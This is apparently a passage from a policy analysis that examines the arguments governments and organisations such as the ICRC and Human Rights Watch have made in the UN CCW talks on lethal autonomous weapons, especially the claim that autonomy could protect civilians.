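The following April, the United States devoted a working paper to the subject, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The delegation starts with driverless cars and surgical robots and suggests that the same technologies could save lives in war. It states that smart weapons "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians", but cites no source for this. The footnotes mostly cite manufacturers, military websites and the press, along with one Wikipedia entry, and the paper contains no figure for civilian casualties.

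The delegation groups its examples into five categories, beginning with munitions that destroy or disable themselves. It mentions mines that stop working once they have served their purpose, anti-aircraft shells that blow up in the air if they miss, and a heavy machine-gun bullet, then under development, that would break apart after a certain distance. A fuse or timer can do this without choosing a target. A mine does explode without a further human decision, but its self-destruct mechanism ends that danger, so the example supports making mines safer, not more autonomous. Only one item in this category directly concerns autonomous weapons, a Pentagon rule that a weapon should stop or get further input from an operator if it cannot finish an attack in the time its commander intended. The rule is a sensible safeguard, but it reduces a risk that autonomy itself creates.

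The delegation then argues that AI could make commanders more aware of civilians. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they do not know anybody is there or mistake them for fighters. AI could search hours of surveillance video, as the Pentagon was already trying to do, and help analysts notice a hospital or a crowd near a target. This is plausible, but such software is a decision-support system, which a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave unrestricted. The benefit also depends on what engineers train the software to find. The delegation describes the Pentagon's project as one that identifies "objects of interest" and says only that greater awareness of civilians "could" follow.

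Software that estimates the effects of a strike raises a similar issue. American planners already used such tools to predict damage around a target in minutes, where an estimate had once taken hours or days. The delegation expected better models to help planners choose the weapon, aim point and angle of attack that would endanger the fewest people. The software is not an autonomous weapon, since it doesn't fire anything. The delegation counted speed as a gain because planners could check their estimates more often, but they could also use the time saved to plan more strikes.

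Most of the examples under automated targeting, where one would expect to find autonomous weapons, are guided munitions or aiming aids that leave a person to decide what to shoot. The AMRAAM air-to-air missile uses radar to find the aircraft that the pilot meant to hit. The laser-guided bombs that destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam flew to a point that an airman had chosen. The DAGR missile was meant to deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its intended target. CROWS, a gun mount for vehicles, tracks targets and lets the crew program areas where the gun will not fire. A TrackingPoint rifle corrects the shooter's aim.

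Two other weapons in the same category come closer. The Small Diameter Bomb II, then under development, could search for targets, classify them and rank them. The CBU-105, a cluster bomb, releases submunitions that detect and attack tanks and armoured vehicles, so the crew that drops it need not know which vehicles it will hit. The delegation says it poses less risk to civilians than a bomb that scatters unguided submunitions. That is probably right, but unguided cluster bombs are among the least discriminate weapons in any air force. A guided missile fired at one tank would be a more demanding comparison.

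The last category is reducing the need for immediate fire in self-defence, and its reasoning is the most persuasive. Troops under attack have seconds to respond and little time to find out who else is nearby. If a robot scouts ahead instead of a soldier, nobody has to shoot to save a life. Radar can trace a mortar shell back to the tube that fired it, and the Boomerang system uses microphones to locate a gunman in less than a second. These examples are remotely operated vehicles and sensors. The only autonomous weapon the delegation cites in this category is C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets, mortar rounds and artillery shells. C-RAM gives commanders time to plan a response, but because it fires at projectiles, campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons that target people would have no reason to ban it.

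Of about twenty examples, only the CBU-105 and C-RAM clearly select targets that no person has picked out beforehand. The Small Diameter Bomb II might do so too, depending on how a pilot used it. None of the examples covers the hardest case, a weapon that searches a town and decides which people to attack.

### The request to encourage innovation

The paper ends by asking other governments to encourage innovation that serves the purposes of the CCW rather than "trying to stigmatize or ban" such technologies. The request covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", the standard phrase for the GGE's subject. The phrase is so broad that a microphone and a self-destructing bullet can count as reasons not to ban a weapon that selects human targets. A government could welcome nearly every example in the paper and still vote to ban such weapons.

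The delegation could reasonably have answered that a loosely worded ban might cover the precise missiles that armies already used. In 2018 there was no agreed definition, and the United States had itself called homing missiles "relatively rudimentary autonomous weapons" the year before. But this is a reason to define the weapons carefully, as the GGE later tried to do. The characterisation that delegates debated in August 2026 excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. It would apparently exclude a missile fired at a chosen aircraft.

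If each step in automation has made weapons more accurate, the next step may do so too. But most of the earlier steps improved how well a weapon hit the target a person had chosen. The dispute in Geneva is about how well a machine would choose the target, which a homing missile's accuracy does not measure.

The delegation's mention of stigma as well as law is also telling, because the United States could have stayed out of a treaty, but disapproval is harder to avoid. Disapproval can affect allies, manufacturers and a government's own voters.

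### Weapons that find their own targets

A year later, the delegation itself separated these kinds of autonomy in the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). It distinguished missiles that home in on a target an operator has selected, software that assesses a possible target for the operator, and weapons that attack targets the commander did not know about when switching them on. The delegation accepted that a reliable homing missile raises no new legal questions, since soldiers use it just as they would use one without the homing function. Most of the targeting examples from 2018 are of this kind.

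As existing examples of weapons that find their own targets, the delegation cited anti-tank mines in a mountain pass and systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. It then imagined a new system that would attack enemy forces as they entered an area, and suggested that this could be more discriminate than a minefield or an artillery barrage used for the same purpose. Using it "might even be regarded as an additional precaution that should be taken". This is the clearest version of the protective argument for a truly autonomous weapon in the American papers, and it goes further than the 2017 remark that states need not necessarily use smart weapons.

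The delegation's comparison of its hypothetical system with mines and shellfire is sound but incomplete. An anti-tank mine cannot distinguish a tank from a heavily loaded truck, and a machine with good sensors perhaps could. But the comparison leaves out an armed drone whose operator watches the pass and decides when to fire. If that drone were available and did less harm, the duty to take precautions would normally favour it over the hypothetical system.

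The 2019 paper also describes benefits that would come after an attack. Weapons could keep automatic logs to help investigators and flag unusual uses, as banks flag suspicious card payments. They could also receive software updates that make them better at avoiding civilians, and record where their shells failed to explode so that clearance teams could find them. These proposals are easier to test than a prediction of fewer deaths, because one can check whether a weapon keeps a log.

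### Guiding principle (h)

The protective argument entered the GGE's agreed texts in 2018, in a list of possible guiding principles. The parties to the CCW endorsed the list, with one addition, the next year. Under guiding principle (h), states should consider using emerging technologies "in upholding compliance with IHL and other applicable international legal obligations". The principle does not mention civilians or require states to buy or ban anything, but the United States could quote it as agreed language in later meetings.

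Richard Moyes objected to the wording in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), describing the principle as a line driven mainly by the United States. He accepted as "technically reasonable" the idea that new technology may reduce the risk to civilians compared with established weapons. But the principle leaves out that comparison, so a weapon seems to protect people when at best it endangers them less than another weapon would.

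Moyes also argued that armies do not need new technology to obey the law, because a commander can always call off an attack. The governments that promote the principle do not usually admit that their commanders currently break the law. He thought they chose the word "upholding" for this reason, since it implies that armies already comply and will continue to.

His argument works against the principle as written, but less well against the broader American claim. Lawful attacks also kill civilians, and the United States wants reductions in those deaths to count as a benefit. The American *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) interprets principle (h) as covering deaths that occur "even when all parties have complied with the law". If so, compliance is a poor measure of the benefit. The same commentary states that accidental harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself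 a violation. A weapon could therefore cause no violations and still kill more civilians than the one it replaced.

In 2020 the United States used the principle to propose that the GGE start a catalogue of ways the technologies could reduce risks to civilians, and offered its five categories from 2018 as the first entries. The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), a statement to the September session, repeated the proposal. In another statement from that session, the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the delegation described achieving humanitarian benefits as one of the principal "challenges" before the group, which made spreading the technology part of the group's task.

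The commentary also proposed that the GGE catalogue risks and ways of reducing them. Together, the lists of benefits and risks might have been useful if delegates had attached evidence to each entry and compared the two for the same weapon. But the United States asked for examples, and examples alone cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

### The draft articles and the 2024 submission

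In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles follow what delegates call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest. Many supporters of a treaty also favour this approach, but in the American-backed version both the prohibitions and the regulations come from existing law.

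In its 2024 submission to the secretary-general, the United States quotes the main prohibitions. States must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians or spread terror among them, to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Because of the word "invariably", a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would not violate the second prohibition, although a separate article forbids commanders to use it where they expect such harm. No government in Geneva defends a right to build weapons that always break the law, so the sponsors concede nothing by proposing these prohibitions.

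The articles on use are more substantial. A soldier who relies on a weapon to choose targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the weapon is likely to perform, how urgent the situation is, and what alternatives there are "consistent with customary military practice". The last factor comes close to the rule that an army should prefer a weapon under human control if it would do less harm, but it is only one consideration among several, and customary practice determines which alternatives count. The articles suggest precautions such as limiting where and when a weapon operates, but say only that commanders "may" find them feasible. On accountability, the submission quotes measures on clear controls, guidance, training and rules of engagement. The same passage praises automatic logs but does not list them among those measures.

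The submission also states the argument against a ban more bluntly than the 2018 paper. New bans or restrictions could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", the government wrote, because they would hold back smart weapons and favour dumb ones. This assumes that an army without autonomous weapons would fall back on unguided bombs. Most treaty proposals would leave guided bombs and remotely piloted drones in service, so the more likely alternative is a precise weapon with a person choosing the target. The American comparison is fairer where jamming cuts the link to a remote operator, because unguided artillery might be the alternative to an autonomous drone there.

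As evidence of safety, the submission cites the Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot systems, which defend ships and bases against aircraft and missiles. It says that states have used such weapons for decades "without legal controversy". That may be true, but a lack of legal controversy does not show that the weapons were safe. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American warplane, killing three airmen. The systems also fire mostly at objects in the air, where there are fewer civilians than in a city, although the Vincennes did destroy an airliner.

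By the New York consultations in May 2025, the claim that autonomous weapons could protect civilians had become an additional point, made after a defense of existing law. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters, "We have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient", and added that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones (*'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*). Like the CNAS statement of 2016, these remarks leave the burden of proof with those who want a treaty.

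### Russia

Russia made its own version of the argument in a 2019 paper, *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It argued that such weapons could make fewer errors than a human operator, aim more accurately and strike civilians by accident less often. They would also reduce the harm that comes from an operator's mistakes, mental and physical state, and "ethical, religious or moral stance". Human Rights Watch had argued that compassion and conscience restrain soldiers, whereas Russia listed a soldier's moral convictions alongside fatigue and error as sources of harm. A fanatic's convictions may well cause harm, but the paper does not distinguish them from a conscript's refusal to fire on a crowd.

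The Russian paper's evidence falls short of its claim, much as the American paper's does. Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without any operator involvement. It classes drones as merely "highly automated" and does not want the GGE to discuss them. Yet the paper lists improved accuracy as a benefit of autonomous weapons and attributes that accuracy to highly automated technology. If the two classes are as different as Russia says, the accuracy of highly automated technology proves little about autonomous weapons.

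In 2024, the Russian Federation sent the secretary-general almost the same sentences it had submitted in 2019. In 2019 it had "presumed", according to the unofficial English translation, that the weapons could outperform human operators, but now it called this "common knowledge". Russia offered no trial, casualty figure or combat record to explain the change.

Most of the 2024 document relies on other reasons. Russia saw no convincing grounds for immediate bans or for adapting the law, and called it premature even to negotiate "rules of behaviour". It wanted to protect states' defence interests and research into peaceful robotics. It accepted human control as an important limit but left its form to each government, and said that "an upper-level control system" could intervene in place of a human operator. It also noted that the duty to review new weapons does not oblige states to publish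 the results. Together, these positions would leave outsiders unable to check whether the weapons spare civilians as Russia says.

Russia also wrote in the document that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights cannot be the "sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. One could accept this and still give humanitarian reasons heavy weight. But Russia treats its own humanitarian claim as established, without similar caution.

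### Israel and India

Israel uses the protective argument least. In its ten-paragraph submission to the secretary-general in 2024, Israel makes the argument in one sentence, saying that weapons based on these technologies may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity and can help uphold compliance with the law. The wording is close to guiding principle (h), and Israel gives no example.

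Israel considers existing law sufficient for any future use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict. It argues that nobody can judge whether such a weapon is legal without knowing where an army will use it and what people contribute to the decision. It also argues that ideas such as control, predictability and reliability may help soldiers follow the rules of war but are not rules themselves. On this view, no existing law requires "human control", so a treaty requiring it would create a new obligation. Supporters of a treaty could agree and reply that they are asking for a new obligation.

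India's position gives more weight to security and development. In March 2024 its ambassador, Anupam Ray, told the GGE that armies were already using weapons with autonomous features on an unprecedented scale. He said that any restriction had to fit this "military reality" and that states lived in "differing security realities" (Ray, 2024, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*). India favours binding disarmament treaties in principle, but thought much more work was needed before negotiating this one. It offered to support a politically binding document instead.

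Ray (2024) also made the protective claim that August, acknowledging legitimate ethical questions before saying that emerging technologies could improve compliance with humanitarian law. India's undated working paper *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* says more cautiously that these technologies "could potentially" do so. Like the United States, Ray warned against stigmatising the technologies, but his reason was their value in reducing poverty, especially in developing countries. This is a serious concern for a country that fears export controls, but it is separate from whether a weapon harms fewer civilians, and a treaty could explicitly exempt civilian uses.

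India has also resisted attempts to spell out the human role. In September 2025, it told the GGE that "context-appropriate" human judgement and control should not imply continuous human involvement while a weapon operates (India, 2025). It said that decisions made earlier, when engineers design and program the weapon and officers plan the mission, should be enough. In the statement, India made no claim about sparing civilians.

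In 2023, a UN General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution that mainly asked for governments' views and a report. Russia and India voted against it and Israel abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). All three governments prefer to discuss the weapons in the CCW, where they can withhold consensus, and a state can object to the forum whatever its view on civilian casualties.

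### Whether the claim had faded by 2026

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write that three arguments recur in every American intervention at the GGE, none of them about humanitarian benefits: existing law already demands human judgement, fixed standards of control would hamper American forces against adversaries without such limits, and commanders and operators remain accountable. They also report that in March 2026 the delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Their claim about every intervention is too strong for the whole history, since the delegation spent much of 2018 and 2020 on benefits to civilians, but it may be a fair summary of recent sessions.

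The record of the final session offers only weak support. The UN posts transcripts made by automatic speech recognition on its website and warns that they are not official records. In its transcript of the opening day, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate asks for the definition of an autonomous weapon to mention lethal force and prefers "human beings" to "humans". He does not claim that the weapons protect civilians. But the chair had asked delegations to skip general statements and work on the text, and the delegate remarked that his government's views were well known, so his silence on civilian protection does not show that his government has stopped believing in it.

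Turkey also wanted a non-binding text. Its delegate asked that day for language saying that human control need not be constant or direct, and warned against turning recommendations into obligations. She wanted weapons to keep enough autonomy to finish their missions or defend themselves when jamming cut their communications. She argued from flexibility, existing law and military need, and did not connect any of these arguments to civilians.

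India's public remarks in 2026 had a similar emphasis. In its *High Level Segment on 24 Feb 2026* (2026), India stressed that weapons systems remain subject to humanitarian law. In June, NDTV reported that India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh had told a UN meeting on military AI that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". He also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries.

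The written papers give firmer evidence of a change in emphasis. The United States devoted forty paragraphs to humanitarian benefits in 2018. Its sixteen-page submission in 2024 gave them a three-paragraph section and scattered remarks elsewhere, and the Pentagon's 2025 comment added them after the legal argument. But the United States was already making its other arguments in earlier papers. The 2017 paper opens by calling the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework", the 2019 paper calls existing law comprehensive, and both discuss accountability.

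Officials who argue for flexibility without mentioning civilians can still rely on part of the humanitarian claim, the belief that machines sometimes do better than people. In its 2024 submission, the United States explains that "appropriate" human judgement sometimes means less human involvement, because a machine can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner. It also cites an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

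The simplest explanation for the change in emphasis is probably that the GGE's work changed. In 2018 delegates were exploring the subject, and a paper about possible benefits suited that discussion. By 2026 they were arguing over individual words in a draft, and could change a sentence by raising a legal objection but not by expressing hopes about future weapons.

American opposition to a treaty stayed much the same while the main reasons given for it changed. This suggests that the policy never rested on the humanitarian argument alone, and that the government would probably have opposed a treaty without it. Officials may still have believed the argument.

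## What states and organisations seeking limits have said in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most detailed legal case for limiting autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2021) warned that users would struggle to anticipate and limit the weapons' effects, and it has called for binding rules ever since. Austria, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots use much of the same legal reasoning, but they also object on moral grounds to letting a machine choose which people to kill. Better technology might resolve the legal objection, but it could not resolve the moral one.

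### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The ICRC, which set out its reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also restrict the area, duration and number of attacks, and require that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off wherever feasible. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a short ICRC paper for the 2026 review conference, states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

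The legal argument builds on Neil Davison's 2017 point that legal duties bind people, not weapons. The ICRC concludes that before switching on an autonomous weapon, the user must make sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. That may be possible for a twenty-minute search of an empty valley, but hardly for an eight-hour search of a town.

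The restriction to objects that are military by nature follows from the same reasoning. A warship normally remains a lawful target, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops is one only during that use. A weapon that searches for trucks of that shape may strike one full of people fleeing.

People's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who steals for personal gain keeps civilian protection, but one who steals to help the enemy loses it during the theft. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Surrender is also hard to recognise, partly because governments disagree about the signs. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, whereas the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle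 may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC adds that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might leave no survivors. That could violate the old prohibition on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive.

In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* added reasons from outside the battlefield. It said that police might use the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals or armed groups might acquire them. Human Rights Watch had similarly argued in 2025 that a machine would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones and that the threat of one could frighten people away from protests. The ICRC proposed a clause against any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The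 GGE's draft had no such clause and no longer included an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC nevertheless urged states to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Gaps in the legal case

The argument about surrender is weaker than it seems, because nobody can surrender to an artillery shell either, and the law permits artillery. The ICRC could answer that a gunner chooses the time and place of a strike, while an autonomous weapon goes on selecting people after its user has stopped watching. That is a good reason for short missions and close supervision. Whether it justifies prohibiting every autonomous weapon that targets people depends partly on how often such weapons would make mistakes compared with soldiers and shells. The ICRC supports its position with legal reasoning and hypothetical cases, which do not establish those error rates.

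The prohibition on unpredictable weapons could be broad or narrow. In its detailed discussion, the ICRC is most concerned about opaque systems, machine learning that keeps changing a weapon's behaviour after launch, and swarms whose members interact in unforeseen ways. Its final recommendations list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples, without further qualification. But engineers can train an image-recognition model, then freeze and test it before an army uses it. The model then does not change in flight, although nobody may be able to explain why it identified a particular shape as a tank. A treaty covering all machine learning would prohibit many of the AI-guided weapons that armies now want, while one covering only systems that keep learning during a mission would prohibit few of them.

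Requiring that civilians be absent would probably prevent the most harm. It would also rule out the benefit that Arkin and the United States hope for, which would have to come mostly in towns. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably tell fighters from residents in towns, and notes that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have not gone better for civilians. Given that doubt, giving up a possible future gain to avoid a present risk is defensible. If the technology improves, though, the rule would block a real benefit, and states would need a way to amend it.

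Supporters of a treaty also have to explain why they need one if existing law is as strict as they say. The ICRC writes that its recommendations are grounded in existing law, and that a rigorous legal review should already produce many of the same limits. An American delegate could reply that a treaty would then add little. The ICRC answers that governments disagree about what the law requires, so a treaty would settle the matter. Israel, for example, holds that no existing law requires human control. The ICRC also points out that states have restricted weapons that armies could sometimes use lawfully. This second point is safer for supporters because it does not depend on proving that autonomous weapons are already illegal.

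### Austria and the demand for human control

Austria has done much of the diplomatic work outside Geneva. According to *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 essay in favour of a treaty, Austria introduced the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, and 152 states voted for the final text. In April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna that 144 states attended. The foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the conference that this was "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation", referring to the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison conveys urgency, but governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons would kill more or fewer civilians, while nobody doubted that atomic bombs would kill large numbers of them.

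Groups of states in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa also issued declarations in 2023 and 2024. They all call for "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer to the GGE's more cautious "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Latin American and Caribbean governments said this would prevent the "further dehumanization of warfare" and keep individuals and states accountable. In Geneva, Argentina, Austria and 21 other delegations asked the GGE in their *Working paper* (2022) to recognise "the centrality of the human element in the use of force".

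These texts show that many governments share a judgement, but they do not provide evidence about how the weapons perform, such as whether a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. The texts matter for the moral objection because one way to assess what public conscience requires is to ask what governments and citizens find unacceptable.

### Compliance and dignity

Human Rights Watch presented the legal and moral objections together in a 2018 report on the Martens Clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the clause in 1899 to break a deadlock at a peace conference in The Hague, and the CCW's preamble includes it. Under the clause, people whom no specific treaty covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch acknowledged that experts disagree about the clause's legal force. Some read it as a reminder that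 customary law still applies, others as a source of law in itself, and others as a guide for interpreting other rules.

The organisation predicted that machines would fail to keep killing to a minimum because they lack compassion and judgement. It then argued that even a machine able to protect life adequately would violate human dignity, because it could not appreciate the value of the life it took and would reduce its target to an object.

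Engineers could in principle prove the prediction wrong. According to the Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), delegates considered an autonomous underwater vessel, then under development, that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships. If it detected a civilian ship, it would hold back or divert its torpedoes. Such a system, if reliable, would answer most of the objection about distinction at sea. Distinguishing civilians from combatants in towns is far harder, but the difference is one of degree.

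The ICRC tries to pre-empt this reply by arguing that the law calls for human judgement, which nobody can reduce to mathematical formulae. This is persuasive when the target is a soldier who may be surrendering, but much less so when it is a warship. The ICRC itself accepts that users can make their judgement in advance where the surroundings are simple enough. If machines became more predictable, users could justify doing so in more places, so this part of the argument also weakens somewhat as technology improves.

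The dignity objection to autonomous weapons does not depend on their error rates. Its supporters often state it in Kant's terms, that one should never treat a person as a mere object. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Pop asked what the claim means and discussed Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn's view that allowing a programmed machine to "decide" to kill a human being abandons the concept of human dignity.

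It is unclear, however, whether the machine decides. The ICRC insists in its legal paper that it is always a person who decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, because it wants that person to remain responsible. Its short paper for the review conference nevertheless describes the weapons as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". The two statements are compatible if the user decides to attack and the machine determines who dies. The complaint would then be that nobody considered the particular victim before killing them. But a gunner who shells a trench does not consider the particular soldiers in it either. The 2024 essay's answer is that an autonomous weapon sorts people by signs such as heat, weight or movement and so reduces them to data points. Thoughtful people disagree about whether this wrongs a soldier more than an unaimed shell does.

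The ICRC's proposed prohibition also fits the dignity argument imperfectly. It covers weapons whose target profile represents a person, but an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with its crew inside. Anyone who thinks that machines should never determine who dies would object to this too, even though the machine classified the tank and not the soldiers. The distinction between people and vehicles makes more sense as a way to reduce legal errors, since tanks are easier to recognise than enemy fighters and do not change their status from minute to minute.

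Anyone who argues for a ban on grounds of dignity must accept that it might lead to more deaths if machines became more careful than soldiers. People accept such consequences for other moral rules, so this does not refute the argument. By its own reasoning, however, Human Rights Watch would still want a ban if its prediction about civilian deaths proved false. The organisation may sincerely believe the prediction and consider it important even if its position does not depend on it, just as American opposition to a treaty did not depend on the opposite prediction.

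### Whether campaigners chose the wrong ground

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, think campaigners have relied too heavily on the prediction that autonomous weapons will be unable to distinguish civilians from fighters. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they warned that if the weapons are unlawful for this reason, they become acceptable once they can make the distinction. They later compared the campaign with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, and found that it was copying methods that had worked for very different weapons.

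Campaigners against mines and lasers could describe a particular object and injury, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It leaves no distinctive wound, and when this comparison was made there were no pictures of its victims. The name "killer robots" attracted attention but also made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped opponents call a treaty premature. Above all, autonomous weapons do not necessarily break the rules campaigners had based their case on, and technical progress might make them more compliant than remotely operated ones.

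The paper recommended putting dignity first, partly because its authors expected the public to react to it more strongly. It also advised campaigners to ask for a legal requirement of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons that nobody could define. It suggested pressing for a majority vote to challenge the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, because too few influential governments were ready to lead a separate process.

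One objection to this criticism is that campaigners had been talking about dignity for years. Goose's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014) called delegating life-and-death decisions to machines an attack on human dignity, and Human Rights Watch gave the idea a central place in its 2018 report. The criticism is therefore about emphasis. It still has some force, since the summary of Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns about civilians "dangerously exposed" to new technology but does not mention dignity.

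Dignity may also be a weak argument in a negotiation. Amanda Sharkey (2018) lists several authors who had already criticised its use against autonomous weapons. A delegate can more easily deny that dignity prohibits a weapon than deny that the principle of distinction does, because no weapons treaty defines dignity and lawyers dispute the force of the Martens Clause. Campaigners who want an argument that would still apply if the weapons became more accurate could instead use the objections about global stability and the likelihood of war that Sharkey also identifies. Even a perfectly discriminating weapon could make it easier for a government to start a war.

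The older arguments had already won over most governments. Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a ban in July 2018, but more than 100 in favour of some binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots put the figure at 130 in 2026, but most of that support existed before Rosert and Sauer published their advice. Campaigners have lacked the agreement of a few military powers, and a better argument about dignity would probably not have secured it.

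Later events support part of Rosert and Sauer's analysis. Human control has become central to the GGE's drafts, as they recommended. A ban on targeting people, the proposal that depends most on dignity, was missing from the August 2026 draft. That month Stop Killer Robots complained that delegates' growing focus on legal compliance risked playing down the broader importance of human control. This is close to what Rosert and Sauer had feared, although military powers would probably have resisted the ban however campaigners had argued for it.

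### China's five conditions

China has supported a ban while defining the banned weapons so narrowly that it might never have to give any up. In 2016 it favoured a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that China's April 2018 position paper dropped this support. A few days after the position paper appeared, the Chinese delegation told the GGE that it wished to negotiate a ban, but only on use, which would have let states continue developing and stockpiling the weapons.

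The 2018 paper listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, and China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) reused them to define an "unacceptable" one. Such a weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill. No human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

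China proposed to prohibit weapons that have all five characteristics. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* noted that treating the characteristics as a package set the proposal apart from others that also divided weapons into prohibited and regulated ones. Requiring all five makes the prohibition much narrower. A drone that searched a town unsupervised and killed anyone its software classified as a fighter would not be prohibited if it had a working off switch, or if its software could not change during the mission. The fourth characteristic also adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could neither stop nor predict.

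China's "acceptable" weapons, by contrast, must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this standard is demanding, but China left each country to decide on its own measures for meeting it. Many weapons would be neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable", such as a drone that attacks only tanks and cannot receive an order to stop, and China did not say what should happen to them.

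In its 2022 paper, China wrote that military AI should help protect civilians and reduce casualties among soldiers, and warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. China's *Working paper* (2025) called for balancing military security needs with humanitarian concerns and for building consensus, but did not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The papers show how narrow the proposal is and how it changed, but the reasons have to be inferred. Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, suggested that Beijing might want to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue, while keeping its freedom to build the weapons. She noted that on the day of the announcement in Geneva, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms. This is consistent with her suggestion, but also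 with China wanting to develop the weapons in case others use them first.

Some evidence suggests that China's position may be sincere. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, Chinese delegates did not regard their definition as narrow. They thought that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. Kania doubted that China's military would use fully autonomous weapons in battle, because its commanders value central control and hesitate to give even their own officers much independence. Such a government could genuinely fear weapons that nobody can stop, and it would lose little by banning them.

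### Pakistan, India and states with little to lose

Pakistan began calling for a ban in 2013, before the CCW talks had started, while India has resisted negotiating one. Rivalry is an obvious explanation, because India has a much larger economy and defence industry, and Pakistan could expect a general ban to restrain India more than itself. Pakistan's conduct in the Conference on Disarmament supports this reading. It has for years blocked negotiations there on ending the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, on the grounds that India holds larger stocks and a treaty would preserve the gap. Both positions are consistent with trying to limit India's military advantage, which is circumstantial evidence of Pakistan's motives on autonomous weapons. But a government that expects to face these weapons also has reason to fear for its own civilians, and Pakistan's record is consistent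 with both motives.

Some supporters would give up almost nothing under a treaty. Costa Rica, Liechtenstein and Panama all signed the 2022 working paper, and none of them has an army. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would give up a useful weapon to protect foreigners. But countries that can't build advanced weapons may have the most to fear from them, so their support can still be sincere. Austria, which does have an army, may also gain influence and prestige by hosting disarmament diplomacy. That too is an inference, and Austria could have this motive and still believe in the cause.

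Support from states with large arms industries is more informative, because they could lose contracts and military options. France and Germany are among those ready to negotiate on the GGE's draft, but the August 2026 version would have let them build autonomous weapons that target people, and being ready to negotiate does not commit a government to sign. One of these states would give up more by renouncing such weapons before its rivals did.

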